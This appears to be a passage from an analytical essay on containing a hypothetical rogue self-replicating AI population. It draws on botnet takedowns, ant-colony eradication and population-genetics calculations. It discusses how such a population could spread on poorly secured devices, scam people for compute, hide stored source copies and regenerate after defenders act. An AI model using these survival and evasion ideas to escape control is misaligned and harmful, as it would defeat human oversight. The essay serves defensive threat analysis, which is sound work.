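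Data-centre hardware is also much faster. Anthropic estimated that two million TV boxes, about as many as in the Kimwolf botnet, could run 133,000 copies of Gemma but would supply only as much computing as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. One H100 would therefore match about 50,000 boxes. Tom's Hardware calls the comparison "very messy", but even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, a population with access to both would have a strong reason to run its computation on H100s.

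The same estimate suggests that a small core of 40 H100s could set up 133,000 copies of Gemma in 71 to 150 hours, the time one copy on TV boxes takes to set up another. Ten H100s would need 12 to 25 days. A fleet in which every copy reproduces, starting from one copy and doubling every 71 to 150 hours, would need 50 to 106 days to reach the same size. After that the fleet would add copies faster than the core, because its capacity to copy would keep doubling while the core's stayed the same.

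These advantages depend on the machines having unequal hardware. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B needed only one data-centre processor, so if every machine in a population had such a processor, each could hold a full source copy. There would then be no hardware reason to have workers that cannot reproduce.

Capable sources are also getting smaller. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than a previous-generation model with more than four times as many parameters. Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models and finds that abilities once limited to the most advanced systems have spread to models that run on consumer devices. Anthropic projected that a model with no more than 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026, though it based this projection on a general index of AI capability that it called a rough guide.

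Sending the missing file to a household device too small for a capable model would not make it a source, so the device is like an ant without ovaries. But a better small model could make it a latent source without any change to its hardware. A core that exists only because of hardware limits might therefore be temporary, and a defender who has confirmed that the workers cannot replace their sources would have to check again whenever a better small model appears.

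In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic researchers suggest that replication might take the form of a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people to pay for computing. The first would probably have many small source copies, while the other two could have a few large ones because they would have better hardware.

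Many members might not need a model. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code handles routine operations and an AI model is used only when something unexpected happens. Most infected devices could then run a small conventional program, while a few machines ran the model. That would keep the number of sources low even if cheap devices became powerful enough to hold a model, because putting one on every device would use memory and network traffic for an ability most devices rarely needed.

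## Botnets: what happened when defenders seized the command servers

In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a malicious program that had infected about 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. By November it was active again. Police and companies have tried many times to stop a large population of programs by capturing the few machines that direct it. The records of these attempts are the nearest thing to real evidence of what removing the source copies of a rogue AI population might achieve.

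Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, define a botnet as a network of infected devices that one actor controls through one or more command servers. The servers can instruct the infected devices, or bots, to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic, and can send them new versions of the malware. The Emotet botnet had several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Some managed the infected computers, some spread the malware to new ones, and others served criminal groups that paid for access to the victims.

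A botnet looks like a few sources with many workers, because the servers supply the program and nothing that happens to a bot's copy affects later versions. But some bots also copy themselves. Emotet spread through an organisation's network once it had reached a few devices, and the banking malware Dridex copied itself onto shared drives. Unlike a source copy, the servers can also change workers that are already running.

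The biggest difference is that people run a botnet's servers. They can keep the program's source code somewhere else, rent new servers and start again, so capturing every server doesn't necessarily capture the source code.

### Emotet and Gameover Zeus

The police who captured Emotet's servers kept them running. According to an FBI warrant application described by the law firm Alston & Bird, on about 26 January 2021 the police replaced the malware on some servers with their own file, which the servers sent to infected computers as an update. The file stopped those computers from communicating with Emotet's operators. Anyone who holds a botnet's servers can control its bots if they accept whatever the servers send.

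The figure of 1.6 million infected computers covers 1 April 2020 to 17 January 2021, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021), so fewer were probably infected on any one day. The police file did not remove other malware, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. Emotet's operators made their money by letting other criminals into infected computers, so a computer could be free of Emotet's operators and still be under someone else's control.

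ASIS International reports two arrests in Ukraine, while OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) cites Ukrainian police as saying only that they had identified two participants. Either way, someone still had the program and could run it ten months later.

In Gameover Zeus, a less centralised botnet that stole banking passwords, any infected computer could pass instructions to the others, according to Alston & Bird. The law firm Hunton gives an estimate of 500,000 to one million infected computers worldwide when the FBI and its partners acted in 2014. Over one weekend they redirected infected computers to a court-approved substitute server while the operators tried to keep control. By 2 June they had freed more than 300,000 computers, the Justice Department announced.

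In July the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. Internet providers and victims had reduced the number of infected computers by 31%, so roughly seven in ten of the originally infected computers still had the program, but the criminals could no longer direct them. Prosecutors had indicted the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he was still free when Kopytoff (2014) reported on the operation in *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million*.

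A network without a single command server can still be taken over. Gameover Zeus used many machines to pass on orders, but a machine can pass on an order without being able to write a new version of the program. Likewise, an AI population in which every worker could relay messages might have only a few source copies.

### Lumma and its customers

Lumma, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency, has an extra layer between the source and the infected machines, because its developer, who lives in Russia, rents it to other criminals. In 2023 the developer claimed to have about 400 active clients. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* explains that customers could create their own versions of the program, and that the most expensive plan, at $20,000, included the full source code. Microsoft found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025.

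On 19 May, the US government seized two of the websites where Lumma's customers logged in. The administrators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after, according to the Justice Department. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, the internet addresses that connected the operation to its victims.

The developer then posted on a criminal forum about the attack, and Trend Micro's *Back to Business* summarises the post. The main server was in a country where the police could not confiscate it, but they had allegedly broken into it remotely and erased its disks twice, including the backups. If this is true, the program must have survived somewhere else. Anyone who had bought the source code would have had a copy.

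Among Trend Micro's customers, the number of accounts that Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. Publishing the identities of Lumma's alleged core members in autumn 2025 seems to have hurt it more. Trend Micro then saw a marked decline in activity as many of Lumma's customers moved to the rival programs Vidar and StealC. Activity began rising again in the week of 20 October, and *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports another surge the following February.

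### Operation Endgame

Most of these actions were single campaigns, but European and North American authorities have repeatedly targeted the same criminal market in Operation Endgame. In May 2024 they arrested four suspects, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024). The targets were mainly droppers, programs that get into a computer and then install other malware. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* lists five, including Bumblebee.

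The authorities targeted Bumblebee again a year later, in May 2025. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists it among seven programs they attacked that month, when they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains. According to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*, this phase targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first phase, and it led to 20 arrest warrants.

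At least two of the seven recovered within the year. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) describes a new version of DanaBot with rebuilt command servers. Latrodectus also reappeared in the second half of 2025. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, took this as support for an old saying that takedowns without arrests only produce smarter criminals. In November 2025 the authorities targeted three other programs, taking down or disrupting more than 1,025 servers and arresting one person in Greece, Cyber Daily reported.

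In the June 2026 phase of Operation Endgame, the authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to three malware services, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). One was StealC, which some of Lumma's customers had adopted. The security company ESET, which took part, found 73 separate groups of command servers for StealC and 53 for Amadey, another of the targets. According to CyberInsider, individual customers ran these groups, which did not share a central system. Capturing one customer's servers would have left the other 125 groups running.

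Yet those customers all depended on a program that someone else wrote. The number of command centres can differ greatly from the number of places where new versions originate, so a defender who counts only command centres may miss the developer.

### Mirai, where anyone can be a founder

Mirai infects devices such as routers and cameras and uses them to flood websites with traffic in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. After its source code became public in 2016, anyone with some technical skill could set up servers and start a separate botnet, so seizing one set of servers was no longer enough to eliminate Mirai.

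Ten years later, new variants of Mirai are still appearing. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that together controlled about three million devices. Three of them, Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid, were Mirai variants, according to Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* (2026). FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that at nearly the same time, Nokia researchers were watching another Mirai-based botnet infect devices and remove rival malware from them.

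Aisuru may have benefited from an earlier takedown. After authorities disrupted the RapperBot botnet in August 2025, the average number of Aisuru bots active each day rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 within weeks. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* describes this as Aisuru filling the gap. The timing doesn't prove that RapperBot's removal caused the growth, but the supply of badly secured devices is limited, and when one botnet loses devices, another can take them over unless someone fixes them.

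Mirai's variants come closer to an evolving population than Emotet's bots did. Each new botnet inherits code from an earlier one, people change that code, and the botnets compete for devices. The variants that capture the most devices may not have the most successors, because people choose which code to copy. Still, many people started Mirai botnets independently, whereas Emotet's infected machines all depended on one group.

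Public model weights, like the Qwen files in Palisade's test, could likewise give a rogue AI population many independent founders.

### New files that are not new lineages

A botnet's program can change constantly without any evolution among the infected machines. The servers of the Storm botnet, which appeared in 2007, repeatedly repackaged its program, so machines infected at different times had different files that did the same work. No infected machine passed changes of its own back to the servers.

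Ife and colleagues measured how quickly three other malware operations changed their files. They used a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week. From one week to the next, up to 60% of the files were new for Dridex and up to 80% for Upatre, a program that installs other malware. For Dorkbot, which steals data and spreads other malware, the figure was almost 100%.

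Some of these differences may have been trivial. For example, Ife and colleagues suggest that each file could have contained a label for the criminal who distributed it. Some files also may not have come straight from a server, since Dorkbot could spread through USB drives too.

Security software can identify a known malicious file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, but even a trivial change to the file changes the hash. If nearly all the files are new each week, last week's hashes will catch almost none of them. Symantec's systems gave Dorkbot lower scores for maliciousness than the other two programs, and Ife and colleagues think the rapid turnover of its files may be part of the reason.

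Dridex and Upatre also changed quickly, but Symantec still rated most of their files as highly malicious. Besides checking a program's hash, defenders can look at what it does and which servers it contacts, and these may stay the same when only the packaging changes. Matching exact hashes still had some value, because a small number of files accounted for most of the downloads.

A thousand different files are therefore poor evidence of a thousand lineages. In a rogue AI population, one source copy could have made them all, and their differences would disappear with the workers. To estimate the number of sources, a defender would have to find out which differences later copies inherited.

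### How long disruption lasts

In the most systematic study of botnet takedowns, *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues collected 127 billion spam messages over a decade at an internet domain that existed only to attract them. For each of 260 internet providers, they calculated the proportion of customers' machines that were sending spam. They then built a statistical model that predicted each week's proportion, mainly from the previous week's, and estimated how far the actual proportion departed from the prediction after 12 takedowns between 2008 and 2013.

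Six of the 12 takedowns reduced spam in the first week. After six weeks, spam was still lower in only three cases, by 17% for Bredolab, 14% for Rustock and 3.5% for Waledac. It had increased after the other nine. When defenders cut off the Virut botnet in January 2013, spam fell by 22% in the first week but was up by 114% after six weeks.

The type of action seems to matter. Seven of the takedowns only cut communication between the bots and their servers, and of these, only Waledac's led to less spam after six weeks. In the two that worked best, defenders physically seized servers. But two successes are weak evidence, and the Bredolab result also includes the effect of Spamit.com's closure, which overlapped with the takedown.

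Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a different market, that of booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars. In December 2022 police seized 49 booter domains, and over half of the sites returned, typically within a day. In May 2023 they seized 13 more, and all of those sites returned, typically within two days. The first wave of seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted six weeks at most.

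Although booters returned quickly, the new sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. British police had also set up fake booters to make customers distrust the market, and some operators gave up. A rogue AI population without customers would not be vulnerable in this way. Booters are also an imperfect comparison because many rely on misconfigured servers that they have not infected.

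Individual botnets have taken much longer than six weeks to return. DanaBot took about six months and Emotet about ten. Total spam or attack traffic can recover sooner than an individual botnet does, because other botnets can expand. Edwards and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the same machines had resumed sending spam or different ones had replaced them.

They attribute most of the long-term decline in spam to better filters, which made spam less likely to reach anyone, and stricter rules for card payments, which made it harder to profit from, rather than to takedowns. Both measures worked regardless of which botnet sent the messages. Cutting off the money might similarly work against an AI population that had to pay for its computing, even if no one found the source copies.

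### Arrests, backups and cleaned machines

Anyone rebuilding a botnet needs the program, the skill to run it and machines to infect. The table compares how far four actions removed these three things.

| Action | Operators | Program | Infected machines | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Alleged leader free | Unknown | Redirected, and 31% cleaned by July | Still out of the operators' control in July |
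| Emotet, 2021 | Two people arrested or identified | At least one copy survived | Cut off by a police file | Active again after ten months |
| Lumma, 2025 | Developer free in Russia | Server reportedly erased, but source code on sale | Cut off from seized domains | Usual level within about two months |
| Mirai variants, 2026 | Authorities targeted some administrators | Public | Cut off from seized servers | Another variant already spreading |

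Arrests help only if they remove the people who could rebuild the botnet. One of Dridex's operators was under arrest by October 2015, yet Ife and colleagues found that Dridex's activity increased during the takedown that autumn, possibly in retaliation. Upatre's downloads fell sharply after Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre, banking malware that Upatre installed. By the following April, Upatre was spreading through a different set of servers. In Edwards and colleagues' study, spam increased after the one takedown that consisted only of arrests.

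Defenders can rarely show that they have destroyed every copy of a program, because a copy that isn't running is easy to overlook. Dorkbot's network activity dropped only briefly after police and companies seized its servers in December 2015, and Ife and colleagues think its operators may have had backup servers ready. Lumma recovered even though its developer said the police had erased the backups.

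Cleaning the infected machines forces the operators to start infecting again. If defenders only cut the machines off from the command servers, the program stays in place for anyone who regains control. Defenders took over the Mariposa botnet's command servers in December 2009, but the attackers soon recovered them and used the bots to attack internet providers.

Cleaning infected computers isn't enough either if the operators remain. Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, and when authorities took it down in 2023, they also had the malware deleted from victims' machines, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown* reports that the disruption lasted for months but that Qakbot came back. It was among Operation Endgame's targets in May 2025. *Post-Mortem of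 a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out that researchers also know much less about cleaning than about attacking servers.

None of these cases isolates the effect of arrests, backups or cleaning, because the authorities usually did several things at once and chose which botnets to attack. The Gameover Zeus takedown is the best evidence that defenders can succeed temporarily without catching the leader, but the court report covers only the first few weeks.

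A rogue AI population could differ most from these botnets in the role of its operators. If no person were running it, there would be nobody to arrest, but there might also be nobody to restart it from a stored file. The bots in these cases could not write a new version of their program or rent a server when their operators lost control, but an AI worker might be able to do both.

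## Ant colonies under attack: killing workers, killing queens and raising replacements

An ant queen stays in the nest while her workers go out for food, so insecticide on the ground kills mostly workers. The queen keeps laying eggs, and new workers replace the dead ones. *Efficacy of Simulated Barrier Treatments Against Laboratory Colonies of Pharaoh Ant* (Buczkowski, Scharf and colleagues, 2005) gives this as the reason surface sprays usually fail to eliminate a colony. Pest controllers often use bait instead, which is poisoned food that workers carry back to the nest.

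### Why the poison has to be slow

Ants feed one another mouth to mouth, so poison in a forager's food can pass through several nestmates and reach the queen. A forager that dies within hours delivers very little of it. Williams (1983), in *The Development of Toxic Baits*, gives the usual standard that fire ant bait should kill fewer than 15% of the ants in the first day and more than 85% within 14 days. The bait also has to work over a tenfold range of doses because, as *Imported Fire Ant History* notes, nobody can control how much each ant gets.

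Few chemicals meet this standard. Between 1958 and 1981 the US Department of Agriculture tested 5,730 compounds on fire ants. About 86% killed too few ants and 8% killed them too quickly. Only 30 had the right delay over a tenfold range, and only two had reached the market as baits when Williams wrote. By contrast, more than 50 of the 150 chemicals that researchers tested for treating single mounds went on sale.

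*Field Evaluation of Perimeter Treatments for Pharaoh Ant* compared treatments applied around the outside of houses infested with pharaoh ants, a small species that nests indoors. A slow-acting bait reduced foraging by 95% at both one week and four weeks. In houses treated with a spray, insecticide granules or a bait containing a contact insecticide, foraging rose by an average of 22%. Since one of these was also a bait, offering the poison as food was not enough.

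Some sprays do reach the queens. Buczkowski and colleagues placed treated surfaces around laboratory colonies of about 4,000 workers and at least 20 queens. Fipronil, which pharaoh ants do not avoid, killed every queen and at least 99% of the workers within six weeks. The surfaces were only three centimetres from the nest, so a colony deep inside a wall might be less exposed. Rust, Soeprono and Reierson add that fipronil acts slowly enough for ants to pass it to nestmates. They found that two faster insecticides knock foragers down before they can establish a trail.

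A poison can also end reproduction without killing the queen. In Williams's laboratory tests, the lowest dose of avermectin killed only 30% of the workers in 16 weeks but left the queens permanently sterile. Similarly, a defender who counted running AI copies could miss a success if a source copy was still running but could no longer make copies.

All these methods work because workers pass something to the queen. An AI source copy doesn't have to receive anything from its workers, so there may be no equivalent of bait. A source that learns from its workers' reports, or pays for its computing with money they earn, depends on them, but it could still check what they send or get the information or money elsewhere. The file that police used against Emotet went the other way, from the command servers to the infected machines.

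A queen whose workers all die will starve, but AI sources with their own hardware could carry on without workers. Attacks on workers alone are then sufficient only if the sources cannot replace them fast enough. For example, if the sources make 200 workers a day and defenders remove a fifth of all workers each day, the number of workers settles at about 1,000.

### How quickly fire ants return

In field trials, Williams and other researchers opened every mound in a plot, estimated the number of ants and looked for worker brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae that become workers). A colony with no worker brood probably had a dead or sterile queen. They combined the number, size and condition of the colonies into a population index. The table gives results from these trials and from Allen and Miller's fipronil trial, described in *Foraging Behaviors of Red Imported Fire Ants*.

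| Treatment | Time since treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avermectin bait, Florida | 6 weeks | Index down 90 to 92%, no worker brood in surviving colonies |
| The same plots | About 5 months | New colonies had moved in |
| Avermectin bait, Georgia | 12 weeks | Index down 81 to 85%, no worker brood in at least 98% of surviving colonies |
| Hydramethylnon bait, Mississippi and Florida | 26 weeks | Control of 59 to 98%, depending on dose and site |
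| Fipronil | 270 days | Foragers down 99% |
| Fipronil | 300 days | Foragers down 68% |
| Fipronil | 360 days | Foragers down 9% |

In the Florida avermectin trial, the treatment had stopped worker production in every surviving colony that the researchers found, yet ants filled the plots again. Each plot was only 0.4 hectares, and young queens could fly in from the surrounding land. Drees (2014), in *How to Plan, Implement, and Evaluate a Spot-Eradication Program*, warns that any untreated infestation within miles can reinfest a treated area. Trials like these show how well a bait works on the colonies it reaches, but their recovery times depend heavily on nearby colonies. Similarly, removing every source copy from one company's network would be only a local success if other sources were running elsewhere.

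### One queen or many

Red imported fire ant colonies have either one queen or many. Drees and Gold (2003), in *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant*, explain that workers in single-queen colonies kill any extra queens and defend a territory, which limits density to about 50 to 75 mounds per hectare. Workers in many-queen colonies tolerate their neighbours, and a hectare can hold 500 mounds and 50 million ants.

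If a single-queen colony loses its queen, it stops producing workers. Unmated queens sometimes lay eggs, which Williams identifies by a brood with no workers in it, so they can't replace the lost queen. In a many-queen colony, poison that reaches nine out of ten queens still leaves one to lay eggs. Many-queen colonies also tend to take in survivors from disrupted mounds nearby, according to American City & County's *Cities find a weapon in the fire ant fight*.

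Single-queen colonies are harder to contain, however, because their young queens can fly up to five kilometres to start new colonies (Wylie, Jennings and colleagues, 2016, *Eradication of two incursions of the Red Imported Fire Ant in Queensland*). Many-queen colonies spread mainly over short distances, or in soil and plants that people move. Australian teams therefore search a wider area around a single-queen nest.

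Colonies with many queens can still be killed. Wylie and colleagues cite evidence that repeated baiting eliminates both single-queen and many-queen fire ant colonies. In *Effects of a juvenile hormone analogue pyriproxyfen on monogynous and polygynous colonies* (2015), a bait that stops young ants from developing eliminated pharaoh ant colonies with one queen and with eight, and all the brood was dead by the eighth week. But one treatment may not be enough. Head Topics' *Multiple-queen fire ant colony found in Auburn as NSW scales up response* reports that in November 2026 officials found live ants at a many-queen nest in Sydney after treating it.

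The queens in one nest all eat food that the same workers bring, so a single bait can reach them all. Ten AI source copies on unconnected machines would not share such a weakness, so they would be harder to remove than ten that relied on the same supplier.

### When colonies split

Pharaoh ants usually start new colonies by budding, in which a group of workers leaves with brood, and often queens, and settles elsewhere. The group can leave without a queen because workers can raise new ones from the brood. Buczkowski and colleagues count any group of at least 50 workers with a queen or some brood as able to start a colony.

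Pest controllers had long believed that repellent sprays made ant colonies bud, but Buczkowski and colleagues found no detailed experiments on the question. When they exposed six colonies to cypermethrin, a repellent insecticide, groups with queens or brood moved to new nests in four of them. No such groups moved in colonies exposed to other insecticides or to water. The spray probably caused the budding, though six colonies is a small sample.

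No colony budded until day 35. Buczkowski and colleagues suggest that the ants may leave only after heavy losses. That explanation fits poorly with the three colonies on vinyl tile. All three budded, even though they ended with an average of 27% more workers than their assumed starting number. Distance from the insecticide may also matter, since pharaoh ants leave within a day when the nest itself is treated.

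Physical disturbance can also split a colony within a day. Buczkowski and Bennett (2009), in *Colony Budding and its Effects on Food Allocation*, removed the covers from nests that held about 3,300 ants and brood. Within 24 hours, the ants had abandoned each nest and divided among four empty ones. When the researchers moved a nest to an unfamiliar tray but left its cover on, only about eight workers moved to the empty nests, and every queen stayed.

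The fragments had much the same mix of queens, workers and brood as the original nest. When the researchers disturbed them again, 30% did not split further. From this they estimated a preferred minimum group size of 469, including 296 workers and 29 queens. Destroying one fragment would therefore leave other complete colonies behind.

An AI population has no evolved tendency to scatter, although someone could design it to. If it scattered, a partial attack could leave a defender with more groups to find. That would help the population survive only if at least one group had a source copy or a latent source.

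### Raising a replacement

A honeybee colony that loses its queen can raise another, but only from very young larvae. *Honey bees consider larval nutritional status rather than genetic relatedness* explains that a female larva can become a queen or a worker during its first three growth stages, depending on what the workers feed it. Eggs take about three days to hatch and these stages last about three more, so the colony has roughly six days after the queen's last egg to start raising a replacement. The new queen must then mate before she can produce workers. Adult workers can't replace her because they produce only males.

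Many termites have no such deadline, because older members of the colony can become breeders. In wood-nesting species a worker needs only one moult to do so, according to *Molecular basis for the reproductive division of labour in a lower termite*. *Extended longevity of termite kings and queens* reports that groups of 50 *Prorhinotermes* workers and ten soldiers began to produce breeders about ten days after researchers separated them from their colony. In *Reticulitermes flavipes*, replacements typically appeared within two to three weeks.

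*Queen and king recognition in the subterranean termite*, which describes the *Reticulitermes* experiment, adds that the researchers had to keep removing the new breeders because their presence stops others from developing. Removing breeders can therefore cause workers to replace them. A termite colony could appear to have one queen and one king for years while containing thousands of potential substitutes.

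*Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems* reports replacement breeders in more than 60% of lower termite genera but only about 13% of higher termite genera. These replacements cannot fly and tend to lay fewer eggs than the original queens, but they inherit a nest and a workforce.

Removing AI source copies is enough only if no worker can replace them. A latent source could replace them, much as a termite worker can, and the change might take less than ten days. There is also no obvious equivalent of the honeybee's deadline, because a stored file does not grow too old to use. This is partly why botnets could return months after police had seized their servers.

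### Two fire ant populations in one city

In 2001 Australian officials discovered two separate populations of red imported fire ants in Brisbane, one at the port and one around the suburb of Richlands. Together they covered more than 36,000 hectares. The government started an eradication programme with a budget of A$123 million and more than 400 staff. At first it used the same methods on both populations.

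Wylie and colleagues report that the programme at the port baited 14,000 hectares from the air 12 times between November 2001 and April 2004, including a two-kilometre margin around every known infested property. Searchers found the last nest in February 2005. The infested area was 8,300 hectares, which made this the largest ant eradication on record when Wylie and colleagues wrote.

The Richlands campaign also seemed to be working by the end of 2004. In 2006 the programme cut its workforce from 367 to 164, as planned. A year later searchers found more than 90,000 colonies in a landfill outside the controlled area. In 2009 an independent review concluded that eradication was impossible with the methods then in use.

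*Delimiting a species' geographic range using posterior sampling and computational geometry* attributes the recovery largely to a failure to find the edge of the infestation. Early searches concentrated on known nests and nearby land, while ants spread unnoticed from around Amberley, further to the south-west. At the port, officials had known where the edge was. The bait could kill colonies in both places, but only if someone had found them.

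The whole programme, including work on other infestations, had cost A$320 million by 2016. Wylie and colleagues do not give separate costs for the two sites. Fire ants now occupy about 700,000 hectares of south-east Queensland, according to Head Topics. The current four-year plan costs A$592.8 million, according to Countryman's *Push to ramp-up fire ant battle as new nest found*.

In the United States, where fire ants were already widespread, eradication failed on a far larger scale. Between 1962 and 1978 government programmes spread bait over about 19 million hectares, much of it more than once, and by the mid-1980s officials had given up on eradicating them from the Southeast. Drees wrote in 2014 that no fire ant eradication had succeeded. The Australian government's *Red imported fire ant* page now lists eight successful eradications, all of separate introductions.

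### Deciding that no queen remains

Even a long period without sightings does not prove that the ants are gone, because the team may have missed a nest. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence* explains that surviving nests of Argentine ants can be only a few metres across, so teams spend much of their effort on the last 1% of ants. Most published eradications have waited at least two years without a sighting before declaring success.

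It is more informative to estimate how likely a search would have been to find them. Suppose p is the chance that a nest remains before the search, and d is the chance that one search would find it. After n independent searches that find nothing, the chance that a nest remains is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p].

If there is a 50% chance that ants remain and each search has an 80% chance of detecting them, the chance that they remain falls to 17% after one search that finds nothing and 4% after two. *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns* recommends a detection chance of about 80% when dogs search for yellow crazy ants at least a year after treatment. In *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore*, Henderson, Charlton and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed version of this calculation to support declaring an Australian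 town free of the species.

The calculation covers only the places where people search. If nobody looks where a surviving nest would be, d is zero and the chance that one remains is still p no matter how many searches find nothing, which was the problem at Amberley.

After the baiting, the programme surveyed the port twice and continued to check it every year. In 2010 six dogs trained to smell fire ants searched the port's main site and found none. The programme also tested the genes of every fire ant colony it sampled in Brisbane, and none has matched the port population since 2005. Genetic tests can also distinguish survivors from new arrivals. When fire ants appeared in 2013 about four kilometres from the site of another eradicated population, at Yarwun, the tests showed that they had come from the United States, whereas the Yarwun ants had come from Argentina.

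A defender would find that distinction harder to make for AI. If two rogue populations used the same public weights, matching files would not show whether the second had descended from the first. A hidden source copy might also be much harder to detect than a hidden queen. A surviving queen needs workers that go out for food, and a trained dog can detect a single worker. A stored copy gives no such sign, so years without activity would be weaker evidence that it was gone.

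## A worked comparison: ten source copies with ten thousand workers

Two imaginary rogue populations have almost the same number of running copies. Population A has 10,000 copies, all of which can make more. Population B has ten source copies and 10,000 workers that leave no descendants. Running the same calculations on both separates the effects of dividing the work from the effects of how new variants arise.

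Nobody has measured these quantities in a rogue AI population, so every starting value below is an assumption, usually a round number. The calculations show what follows from those values, not how a real population would behave.

### How many copies count

Assume that B replaces all its copies at once, that each source makes 1,001 of the 10,010 new ones, and that ten of these, picked at random, become the next sources. The average number of offspring per copy is 1, because the workers have none. The variance in offspring number is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

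V = (10 × 1,001²) / 10,010 − 1² = 1,000.

The effective population size (Ne) is (N − 1) / V, which is 10,009 / 1,000, or about 10. In A, assume that the parent of each new copy is chosen at random. V is then about 1, and Ne is about 10,000.

If new sources were not chosen at random, and each source instead made exactly one successor, all ten lineages would continue and neither chance nor selection would change their shares.

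*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead treats each running instance of an AI system as an individual, so population size measures computing power. By that count B is slightly larger than A, but the count doesn't show how many copies affect what later ones inherit.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the theory of drift to AI models that learn from the output of earlier models. The operator can counteract drift by merging models, adding real data or selecting among the results. B's sources could do the same, so an Ne of ten describes a population that takes no such steps.

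### The fate of one useful variant

Suppose that one breeder in each population has a new variant that gives it 5% more descendants. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that such a variant eventually spreads to every breeder. In the version for clonal populations given by Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, the chance is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

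where s is the advantage and N is the number of breeders. With s = 0.05 and N = 10, this is 0.095 / 0.632, or 15%. With N = 10,000, the bottom of the fraction is practically 1, and the chance is 9.5%.

| Effect on number of descendants | Chance of taking over A | Chance of taking over B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more | 9.5% | 15% |
| None | 0.01% | 10% |
| 5% fewer | Practically zero | 6% |

Once a useful variant has appeared, it is more likely to take over B than A. Most of its chance in B comes from luck, since a variant with no effect takes over B 10% of the time. Selection makes a useful variant about 950 times as likely to take over A as one with no effect, but only 1.5 times as likely to take over B.

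These figures assume that each population replaces all its breeders at once. Alexandre and colleagues show that replacing them one at a time halves Ne, so ten sources would have an Ne of about five. The useful variant's chances would then fall to about 5% in A and 12% in B. Kimura's formula is an approximation for large populations, but it works well here. For B with one replacement at a time, it gives 12.4%, and the exact formula in *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) gives 12.3%.

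New variants also appear more often in A. If copying errors give one new breeder in 10,000 a variant with this 5% advantage, A gets one such variant per generation, and about every 11 generations it gets one that will eventually take over. B gets one per thousand generations, and one that will take over about every 6,600. The actual rate of takeovers in A would be lower, because each variant needs hundreds of generations to spread through 10,000 copies and several would compete at once. Even if only one could spread at a time, A would still adapt many times faster than B.

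### Surviving an attack by evolving

Evolutionary rescue is the survival of a declining population because a better-suited variant arises or spreads in time. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, calculate how likely it is after a sudden change for the worse. Let r be the rate at which the population shrinks per generation, s the variant's advantage over ordinary members, and u the chance that a copying error produces it. About Nu/r copies of the variant arise before the population dies out, and each has a chance of roughly 2(s − r) of escaping early loss by bad luck. The chance of rescue is therefore

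1 − e^(−2Nu(s − r)/r).

Suppose an attack shrinks the breeding population by 1% per generation, the variant has a 2% advantage and so grows by 1%, and u is 1 in 10,000. In A, about 100 copies of the variant arise, each with a 2% chance of becoming established. On average two do, and the chance of rescue by at least one is 86%. In B, N is ten, because a change in a worker disappears with that worker. On average 0.1 copies of the variant arise, and the chance of rescue is 0.2%.

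A's 86% chance of rescue depends on how fast the population shrinks, because a faster attack leaves less time for a useful error to arise. If the population shrank by 10% per generation and the variant still grew by 1%, only about ten copies of the variant would arise in A. The chance of rescue would fall to 18% in A and 0.02% in B.

Experiments with bacteria support the general pattern. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that larger populations were more likely to survive an otherwise lethal antibiotic. Populations that started with more genetic diversity were also more likely to survive, even when population size was the same.

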